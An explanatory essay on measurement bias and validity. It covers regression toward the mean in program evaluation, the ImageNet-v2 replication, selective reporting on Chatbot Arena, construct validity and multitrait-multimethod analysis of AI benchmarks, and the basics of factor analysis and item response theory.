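Statistical adjustment has the same weakness as matching. In the hiring example, that weakness gave the famous university credit it didn't deserve. *Control of spurious association and the reliability of the controlled variable* (Kahneman, 1965) discussed this problem in a psychology journal more than twenty years after Thorndike's paper.

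This problem became a public controversy over Head Start, the US preschool program for poor children. In 1969 the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University compared children who had attended Head Start with others from the same schools, and concluded that the program had virtually no effect on cognitive test scores. Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher objected in 1970 that such evaluations systematically make a program look harmful. The program takes the neediest children, so the children left for comparison are usually more able, and neither matching nor regression adjustment fully removes the difference.

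Barnow (1972), in *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect*, wrote out the model behind this objection. Each child has a fixed ability, and the tests before and after the program measure it with independent errors. A regression of the second score on the first score and on enrollment then gives enrollment a coefficient of

(1 − reliability) × (mean ability of enrolled children − mean ability of the others),

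even if the program does nothing. This is Thorndike's gap again. Barnow simulated 2,000 children, with mean abilities of 4 for the enrolled and 6 for the rest and a reliability of 0.5 within each group. The formula predicts a false effect of −1, and the regression estimated −0.996.

But Barnow showed that Campbell and Erlebacher had claimed too much. Suppose the children all come from one population and the program admits those who score below a cutoff on the first test. The admitted children are less able on average, yet the regression isn't biased. Everyone's score regresses toward the same mean, so once the first score is known, enrollment adds no information about ability. Barnow's simulation of this case gave an estimate of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Random admission within each level of family income and status also avoids the bias if the regression includes that level.

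These results assume linear relationships and no differences in how fast children develop. They leave the Head Start question open, because the answer depends on how the centers actually chose children, which Barnow thought nobody yet knew well enough. The evaluation also had no test scores from before the program.

### The accuracy drop on ImageNet-v2

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether image classifiers would do as well on new images as on the standard ImageNet test images. They built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.7 percentage points, which was puzzling because they had tried to make the new images as easy to recognize as the old ones.

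They measured ease by selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agree that a picture belongs to its class. They collected candidate pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and had about ten annotators judge each candidate and each picture in a sample from ImageNet. Then they chose new pictures so that selection frequencies in each class had the same distribution as in ImageNet. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, they chose four of the ten new goldfish pictures from that range.

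*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this procedure matches two different groups on a noisy score. ImageNet's builders had already filtered out unclear pictures, but the Flickr candidates had not been filtered this way. A Flickr picture that 75% of annotators accepted was therefore more likely to have scored above its true acceptance rate by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score.

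They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in one pile always lands heads, and every coin in the other is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads every time, as the rigged ones did. About one fair coin in a thousand will do this. The flips already recorded can't distinguish it from a rigged coin, but another ten flips almost certainly would.

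Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement, like flipping the coins again, with 40 new annotators for each image. Recht's team had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-v2. The new averages were 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, so the ImageNet-v2 images were harder to recognize after all. Both averages rose, probably because the new study admitted only annotators with good records.

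A change of annotators could also have caused the new gap, so the team went back to the original ratings. When they repeated the matching with five ratings per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was responsible. The five ratings used for matching also averaged 2 to 3 points higher than held-back ratings of the same pictures.

Reweighting the new images to match ImageNet on the 40-annotator ratings reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty ratings are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for that noise with the jackknife, a standard method, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Using a statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The size of the remaining drop depends on the method, but even the simplest correction explains about half of the original drop.

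The remaining drop in accuracy could come from a real weakness of the classifiers on new pictures, too much tuning to the old test set, or more bias of the same kind. More bias is possible because Engstrom and colleagues did not model differences between strict and lenient annotators, and because the ImageNet pictures had passed two rounds of judging, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

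The reanalysis also weakened an argument that researchers had drawn from ImageNet-v2. Originally, each point gained on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on the new set, which seemed to show that developers had not overfitted the old one. After the correction, the ratio was 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, so the data no longer show faster progress on the new images.

### Kelley's formula in insurance and image rating

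Engstrom and colleagues illustrated the bias with beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Suppose the true selection frequencies of Flickr pictures follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, and those of ImageNet pictures follow Beta(α + 1, β), which is shifted slightly upward. If n annotators rate each picture and the builder matches the ratings, the true frequencies in the new set follow a mixture:

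n / (n + α + β) × the ImageNet distribution + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × the Flickr distribution.

If α and β are both 2 and there are ten annotators, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14. The new set would look as if 29% of its pictures came unfiltered from Flickr. Forty annotators would reduce that share to 9%, but the bias disappears only as the number of annotators goes to infinity.

The weight n / (n + α + β) is the reliability of the Flickr ratings, the same number that appears in Kelley's formula. For a beta distribution, the chance variance of a single yes-or-no rating is, on average, α + β times the variance of the true frequencies. Averaging n ratings divides the chance variance by n, so

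reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + (α + β) × Var(T) / n) = n / (n + α + β).

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer if we start with one annotator, whose reliability is 1 / (1 + α + β), and lengthen the "test" to n annotators.

Actuaries have used this quantity for more than a century under the name of credibility. An insurer that sets a premium for one employer's workplace accidents has a few years of that employer's own claims, which are noisy, and the average for the whole industry, which may not fit. The standard compromise is

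premium = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × industry average, with Z = n / (n + k).

Here n is the amount of experience and k is a constant. Albert Whitney, an American actuary, derived the formula in 1918. In 1967 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann defined k more generally as the variance from year to year within one policyholder divided by the variance between policyholders. For yes-or-no outcomes with beta-distributed chances, that ratio is α + β. If k is 4, an employer with four years of claims would pay a premium halfway between the rates implied by its own record and the industry's.

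In the model of Engstrom and colleagues, the average selection frequency of the new set is lower than ImageNet's by (1 − reliability) times the difference between the ImageNet and Flickr means. The same expression gives the difference between Thorndike's groups of pupils and between Barnow's groups of simulated children. Engstrom and colleagues cite work on matching in causal inference and a plant ecology textbook, but not Kelley, Thorndike or Campbell. Knowing the older results would have saved them a derivation. It might have helped Recht's team more, because a standard warning against matching groups with different averages applied directly to their design.

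### Picking the best of many

Picking the highest score selects especially strongly for noise. Suppose ten systems are equally good and a benchmark measures each with a standard error of one point. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. This expected excess grows slowly with the number of systems, from 0.6 standard errors with two to 2.0 with 27 and about 2.25 with 50.

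Kelley's formula also applies here. If the systems are equally good, the differences between their scores have a reliability of zero, and the best estimate for the winner is the group average. Usually the systems do differ. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of one point, the same as the measurement error. Reliability is then 0.5, and the top scorer of ten will on average be 2.2 points above the group mean. Half of that lead is real superiority and half is luck. Picking the top scorer is still the right decision, but it is a mistake to expect it to match its published score when tested again.

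In 1971, three petroleum engineers, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described this problem in bidding for drilling leases. Each oil company relies on its own uncertain estimate of the oil underground, and the winner is usually a company whose estimate was too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

The same disappointment can occur without competition, when a single decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. The online bibliography *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* notes that estimates of unequal accuracy regress by different amounts, which can change which option is best. For example, in a group of systems averaging 70, one might score 80 on a short test with a reliability of 0.5 and another 78 on a long test with a reliability of 0.9. Kelley's estimates are 75 and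 77.2, so the system with the lower score is the better choice.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each system. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

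To test how much this practice could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation with differing variants, the best score rose much further, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain: about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

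The operators disputed both results. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the two copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The better of two identical copies would therefore score 6 points too high on average. With 27 independent copies, the excess would be about 22 points.

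The operators' objection to the simulation is stronger. Their technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. If one variant really is better, helping its developer find it is part of a benchmark's purpose. LMArena simulated the luck alone and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Theory gives a similar figure of about 14 points, because 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents leave a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average. The bias was probably nearer to 10 or 20 points than to 100, which was still enough to move a model past several rivals.

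The ranking can be unfair even when the differences between variants are real. Singh and colleagues also simulated two companies, and the one with weaker models on average overtook the other by testing several and publishing the best, while its competitor entered only one. LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, subject to capacity, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. But readers can't easily compare companies by their best variants without knowing how many each one tried. Developers may also have tuned their variants to voters' tastes, which is a different problem from luck.

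LMArena also argued that the bias vanishes as new votes come in after a model's release. How fast this happens depends on what the site does with the old votes. If it pools 3,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the original excess remains. A score based only on the new votes would have none. Arena's policy in force from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. The site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a published limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores.

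A fixed benchmark doesn't collect new votes. A developer who reruns the winning variant gets the same questions, so any luck with those questions stays in the score. But variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so luck differs less between them and picking the highest scorer inflates the score less. If the errors of ten equally good variants have a correlation of 0.9, the highest score will be about 0.5 standard errors too high on average, compared with 1.5 if the errors were independent.

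In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that 27 related variants called for the same safety margin as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation between them. That correlation is hard to estimate even when the variants are public. For one family of models, it was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated the subjects of the MMLU exam as the random sample. Outsiders can't measure it at all for a company's private variants.

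Yang and Chen therefore calculated how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing, under different assumptions about the correlation. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six fixed benchmarks. Of 394 leads by one model over the next, 391 were too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The third-ranked model had one of the other three leads, but it would no longer be convincing if the developer had tried as few as three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of three standard errors remained convincing under every adjustment they tried.

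## How can one show that a test measures what its name says?

Suppose a system leads a reasoning benchmark by a margin too wide to be luck. The system is better at something, but that might be recognizing familiar kinds of question, or keeping to the answer format, rather than reasoning. Rerunning the benchmark won't show which, because any skill that raises the score every time is part of the true score, as reading speed was in the hiring example. The benchmark's builders need to show construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct in the benchmark's name.

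### Tests without a yardstick

Some tests are easy to check. An employer who picks workers with a block-arranging test only needs to compare the scores with the workers' later performance. A teacher can check a spelling test by asking whether its words are a fair sample of the words pupils should know. But nobody can compare a test of anxiety with anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to check such tests in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Their paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that was deciding what developers should investigate before publishing a test.

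An expert's rating may be no more valid than the test it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that treats counting the dots in a printed figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and a researcher who checks it against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist admits that the patient was rather easygoing but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the researcher has no reason to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test.

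They proposed writing down what a theory of the construct predicts and checking many of those predictions instead of one. Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking, but hardly correlate with social class or career aims. Ambition would explain the sweating but not the other results, so the anxiety interpretation becomes more credible.

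Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of predicted relations a nomological network. Some of these relations may link one construct to another, but others must link constructs to things people can observe, or no data could count against the theory. When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory wrong, or the experiment flawed. Researchers may change the theory to fit the result, but they then have to test the new version on fresh data. Otherwise, they could defend any test by adjusting the theory.

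A test can also become more trustworthy than the judgments that first supported it. People accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched what they felt. They came to prefer it because different observers got the same reading, and because it revealed regularities, such as steady melting points, that people had not detected by touch. Binet's intelligence scale likewise gained acceptance because its results matched teachers' judgments, and psychologists later used it to overrule those judgments.

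Correlations can set limits on how much of a test's reliable variance reflects the trait it is named for, though they seldom give a single number. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires invention, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%. The share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

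### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two tests can agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different traits. If both are questionnaires, people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. They defined reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. A researcher needs at least two traits and two methods to separate the influence of trait from that of method.

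Suppose the hiring firm measures problem-solving and teamwork, each with both a written test and a supervisor's rating. The table gives invented correlations, with reliabilities in parentheses.

| A matrix that passes | Problem-solving, test | Teamwork, test | Problem-solving, rating | Teamwork, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving, test | (0.85) | | | |
| Teamwork, test | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
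| Problem-solving, rating | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Teamwork, rating | 0.12 | **0.50** | 0.35 | (0.75) |

Each figure in bold is the correlation between two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske required these correlations to be clearly above zero, which they called convergent validity. They also required discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits should agree less. The bold figures should therefore exceed the correlations between different traits, whether those traits are measured in different ways (here 0.15 and 0.12) or in the same way (here 0.25 and 0.35). If there are three or more traits, they should also show the same pattern of relations to each other whichever method the researcher uses.

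Another firm might get these results:

| A matrix that fails | Problem-solving, test | Teamwork, test | Problem-solving, rating | Teamwork, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving, test | (0.85) | | | |
| Teamwork, test | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Problem-solving, rating | **0.20** | 0.22 | (0.75) | |
| Teamwork, rating | 0.18 | **0.15** | 0.70 | (0.75) |

The rest of the matrix suggests that the two written tests share a method and little else, so the correlation of 0.60 between them is weak evidence that good problem-solvers work well in teams. The rating of problem-solving correlates slightly better with the teamwork test than with the problem-solving test. Correcting the 0.70 correlation between the two ratings for attenuation gives 0.70 / 0.75, or 0.93, so the supervisors seem to have formed one general opinion of each person and used it for both ratings. Psychologists call this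 a halo effect. More questions and more ratings wouldn't remove it, because it isn't random error.

Most of the real matrices that Campbell and Fiske found showed this failure. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with each other, but each rating correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. In Robert Thorndike's 1936 study of a "social intelligence" test, three parts of the test correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and mostly higher with the parts of an ordinary intelligence test. The best data came from ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists by themselves, their teammates and the staff, but even there only 13 of 22 traits showed clear validity in every comparison.

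A failed matrix doesn't show what went wrong. One or both of the methods may be bad. Campbell and Fiske add that the trait may not be a single thing, in which case researchers should revise the concept rather than throw out the test. A successful matrix shows only that a trait differs from the other traits the researchers thought to include.

### Score interpretations and real attributes

Cronbach and Meehl had remarked that researchers validate an inference from a test rather than the test itself. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, made this idea central to the theory of validity, which he treated as a property of how scores are interpreted and used. The hiring test that rewards fast reading can therefore be valid for forecasting ratings but invalid as a measure of problem-solving.

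Messick described two ways in which an interpretation of test scores can fail. The test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may also reflect something else (construct-irrelevant variance). The coding benchmark whose checks rejected working solutions had the second fault, because its checks made tasks harder for reasons unrelated to coding. People can disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers' standards call "mathematical power".

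Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity. A group's low scores point to a flaw in the test if they result from needless reading demands, but they are a matter for social policy if the test has correctly measured a difference.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this had become too complicated. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are irrelevant. The definition exposes a weakness of networks. If fast readers also tend to be good problem-solvers, a test of reading speed will show many of the correlations that a theory of problem-solving predicts, even though it measures reading speed. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute produces the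 answers. Messick also thought that studying the processes behind people's responses might be the most illuminating evidence, so the two positions overlap in practice.

The causal definition works less well for constructs that people have assembled from parts, such as socioeconomic status. Income, education and occupation are usually thought to make up a person's status, and it would be odd to say that status causes all three. Either an index of the three measures nothing, or a measure doesn't always have to be caused by what it measures. This matters for AI because "safety" may be closer to socioeconomic status, which is a combination of parts, than to temperature, which is a single property that causes a thermometer's readings.

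### Construct validity in machine learning

The vocabulary reached machine learning largely through research on fairness. In a paper first circulated in 2019, Jacobs and Wallach argued that many unfair outcomes arise when developers treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing. One of their examples is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Another example is a commercial model that American school districts use to measure teachers' effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. The model assumes that, apart from random error, only past and present teachers move a pupil's score away from the local average, so a pupil whose parents hired a tutor would improve the teacher's rating.

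Jacobs and Wallach applied the same reasoning to fairness. People who propose rival formulas for fairness often disagree about what fairness is, even though their disagreement seems to be about mathematics. No validation study can settle that disagreement, because it concerns values. Jacobs and Wallach wanted people to argue about those values openly.

In 2021 Deborah Raji and colleagues examined benchmarks of general ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes their definition of a benchmark as a dataset and metric taken to represent particular tasks or abilities. Anyone can inspect the dataset and the metric, but the claim that they represent an ability needs an argument. According to *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), Raji and colleagues held that broad claims about benchmarks routinely went beyond the particular tasks the benchmarks contained.

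In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to count how often the builders argued that their benchmark measured what they said it did. Branford and Kraft report that more than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or none, and that slightly less than half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it. They conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless", but the counts support a weaker conclusion, that users often can't tell which benchmarks to trust. A benchmark can measure its concept well even if its builders never defended it, and reasonable people may contest a clear definition.

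A definition has to fit the test's purpose. Branford and Kraft describe a 2025 framework by Wallach and colleagues in which test builders first choose one of a word's many meanings, then design an instrument to measure it. A software engineer may want to know whether a model's arithmetic is accurate enough for a product, while a cognitive scientist may want to know whether it solves problems as people do. Both would say they were measuring mathematical ability, but they might need different tests.

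### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and the other 39 covered safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior). They left out benchmarks that needed human graders or long conversations, and those whose data weren't public.

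The researchers could not build a proper matrix, because nobody had designed these benchmarks to pair each concept with each method. They also had no validated benchmark to compare the others with. They therefore grouped benchmarks whose builders had described similar aims, and checked whether the benchmarks in a group ranked the models in a similar order. The grouping took some judgment. For example, they put two benchmarks under safety detection, though one's builders wrote of "safety discrimination capabilities" and the other's of a "content safety dataset".

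The researchers excluded eight benchmarks before the analysis. On four, the best model scored hardly better than the median one. On the other four, model rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those from HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results from Stanford. The average was 0.74 for ten other benchmarks shared with HELM, but the comparison was rough because only three models appeared in both collections. The four benchmarks with low correlations used free-form answers, scored by exact match with the key. The researchers think formatting differences probably caused the disagreement, which would be an example of Messick's irrelevant variance.

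Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks converged but mostly failed to discriminate. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models much as other reasoning benchmarks did, but so did knowledge benchmarks. Only summarization benchmarks ranked them differently. Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison on individual questions, using a statistical model that gives each AI system either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored its predictions of held-out answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the score by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. There was thus no more reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning benchmark from another.

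This doesn't mean that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and larger models tend to be better at everything. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged four to fourteen for a similar reason. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability may drive many of the scores and suggest removing its influence in future work. Still, their result means that high scores on these reasoning benchmarks give a developer little evidence of reasoning in particular.

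Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Benchmarks labeled refusal, safety detection or bias often had near-zero or negative correlations with others under the same label. Modeling a separate ability for each benchmark improved the predictions by 0.032 on average within a safety concept, compared with 0.012 within a capability. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

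Desai and colleagues reject the conclusion that weak correlations make the safety benchmarks bad, because the concepts being measured may have many aspects. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that are useful even though they needn't correlate with each other. Similarly, a model might refuse to help with weapons but readily write insults, so one benchmark could correctly rank it high on refusal and another low. Random error would also weaken the correlations, and dropping the benchmarks with the smallest gaps between models guards against only part of it. Whatever the cause, a company that reports one refusal benchmark has shown little about how its model would do on the others.

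The researchers count the pairing of refusal and over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, as a success. Models that scored well on one kind of benchmark tended to score badly on the other, and separate abilities helped more for this pairing, by 0.062, than for any other. But a single tendency, in this case a general readiness to refuse, can also produce a strong negative correlation if the benchmarks score it in opposite directions. The shared-ability model can't represent a reversed relation, so it might fit badly even if one tendency explained everything.

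### Shared formats and a mislabeled benchmark

Campbell and Fiske's worry that tests can correlate because they share a method also applies to benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, while sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. A multiple-choice test of refusal, for example, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-answer tests of refusal.

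Some of this may come from judges that favor the same systems on every benchmark they grade. Writing a free answer may also be a real skill that multiple choice doesn't test. The data can't separate these explanations. Format and concept also overlap in these benchmarks, which nobody planned as a set, so the exact sizes of the coefficients are less reliable than their order.

The effect of method was plainer in bias benchmarks. Results for gender and race from a single benchmark agreed better than results for gender from two different benchmarks. If "gender bias" were one thing, the two gender results should have agreed better.

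BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems to be misnamed. It asks questions about ambiguous situations, such as which of two people is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ryan Burnell and colleagues had already linked BBQ to reasoning in 2023. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in the announcement of a commercial model.

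In another bias test, a model predicts from a person's race, sex, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and is penalized for gaps between groups. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, but the correlation was negative, perhaps because models with more knowledge of real inequality produce larger gaps. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both tests, because bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with each other that even a modest influence of general ability could make a bias test correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks. By the same method, OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, did fit its own label better than any capability, by a margin of at least 0.52.

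The main results held when Desai and colleagues analyzed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released later. They published all the answers and scores, so anyone who builds a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

### Rankings, predictions and networks

A developer might reply that none of this matters, because a benchmark only has to rank systems usefully. This view has some support in psychology. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a test used purely for prediction needs no construct. Hogan Assessments, which sells personnel tests, goes further, doubting that the underlying traits exist and defining validity as the ability to predict outcomes. Under that definition, a measure of sales performance is valid if it predicts sales performance. The overlap between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks would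 then be useful, because a buyer could run whichever is cheaper and get nearly the same ranking.

But a ranking is useful only if it predicts something the buyer cares about. Somebody has to collect evidence that it does, which requires a good record of the outcome, and that is often hard to get. Cronbach and Meehl noted that a counselor must usually forecast behavior in situations where nobody has tried the test, and can do so only with some idea of what the test measures. Buyers of AI systems are often in the same position. The defense of rankings is weakest for safety. A regulator needs to know whether a model is safe enough, and the top model in a ranking may not be. If two safety benchmarks rank the models differently, choosing between the benchmarks requires deciding what "safe" means.

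In 2026 philosophers and measurement researchers were still arguing about whether the evidence for a test must include a theory of what it measures. The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane developed an approach in which a test's user writes out each step from score to decision and supports each one. Timo Freiesleben objected that this can't give a word like "reasoning" its meaning, and that capability benchmarks need a nomological network, a theory that links the capability to other traits and to observable behavior. Reynolds, who reports the objection, defends Kane's approach for the narrower job of checking whether evidence justifies a particular use. For a legal AI tool, that check doesn't require deciding whether the tool reasons.

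Reynolds worries mainly that separate pieces of good evidence may not connect. A benchmark might show that a model answers questions about legal texts it has been given. A law firm's own study might show that memos drafted with the finished product are reliable once lawyers have checked them. Both can be sound, but they concern different things, and the firm's study would justify using the product even if the benchmark had never existed. A theory of legal reasoning wouldn't connect them, since it can't show that lawyers catch the product's mistakes. Vendors had advertised such products as free of invented content because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found invented content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

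The two positions are closer than they sound, because Reynolds agrees that anyone who credits a model with reasoning should provide some theoretical or causal evidence. The evidence needed depends on the claim. A firm that only wants reliable memos can test the memos the model writes, but a developer who announces progress in reasoning is making a claim about a construct and needs to test predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

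Psychology's record suggests that asking for networks won't be enough. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. The preprint *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* attributes the problem to vague constructs, routine statistics and the habit of revising the network after seeing the results. A useful network for a reasoning benchmark could start small. Before running any models, the benchmark's builders might predict that scores will fall as problems require more steps, stay the same when the characters' names change, and rise little when a model learns more facts. If changing the names lowered the scores, the builders would have to explain why and then test the explanation on new problems.

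## Can a few underlying abilities explain scores on many tests?

The study of 56 benchmarks found that reasoning tests and knowledge tests put language models in much the same order. Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern among English schoolchildren in 1904. Children who did well in classics also tended to do well in French and mathematics, and to be better at telling musical notes apart. He proposed that one general ability, which he called g, contributed to every score. His way of checking this idea grew into factor analysis, a family of methods that explain correlations among many tests by a few unobserved quantities.

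### Spearman's general factor

In Spearman's model, each score is partly g and partly something peculiar to the test, including error. If all scores have the same mean and spread,

score on test i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ,

where λᵢ, the test's loading, is its correlation with g. If the leftover parts are unrelated to each other, two tests can correlate only through g, so

correlation between tests i and j = λᵢ × λⱼ.

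Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their correlations will be:

| | Vocabulary (0.9) | Arithmetic (0.8) | Puzzles (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (0.8) | 0.72 | | |
| Puzzles (0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Memory (0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The model explains six correlations with only four loadings, so the data can contradict it. If an analyst splits the tests into two pairs and multiplies the correlations within the pairs, the product should be the same for every split. Here 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.30. Real tests often break this pattern, because two tests of similar content correlate more than g alone would predict. In the 1930s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone therefore extended the model to several factors. With several factors, however, many different sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, so the analyst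 has to choose among them on other grounds.

### A curve for every question

Factor analysis usually starts from whole test scores, which depend on the questions. Someone who gets 70% on an easy test may be less able than someone who gets 40% on a hard one. Item response theory deals with this by modeling each answer separately. Frederic Lord in the United States and the Danish statistician Georg Rasch worked out early versions in the 1950s, and Allan Birnbaum contributed the form that became standard to Lord and Novick's 1968 book:

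chance correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's latent trait, the unobserved ability that the model assumes to lie behind the answers. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which someone has an even chance. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises around that point. Take an easy item with a = 1 and b = −1, and a hard one with a = 2 and b = 1:

| Ability θ | Chance on the easy item | Chance on the hard item |
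|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Rasch gave every item the same discrimination, so the difference between two people's log-odds of success is the same on every item. Birnbaum also described a version with a third number for guessing, which keeps the probability of success from falling below, say, 0.2 on a question with five options.

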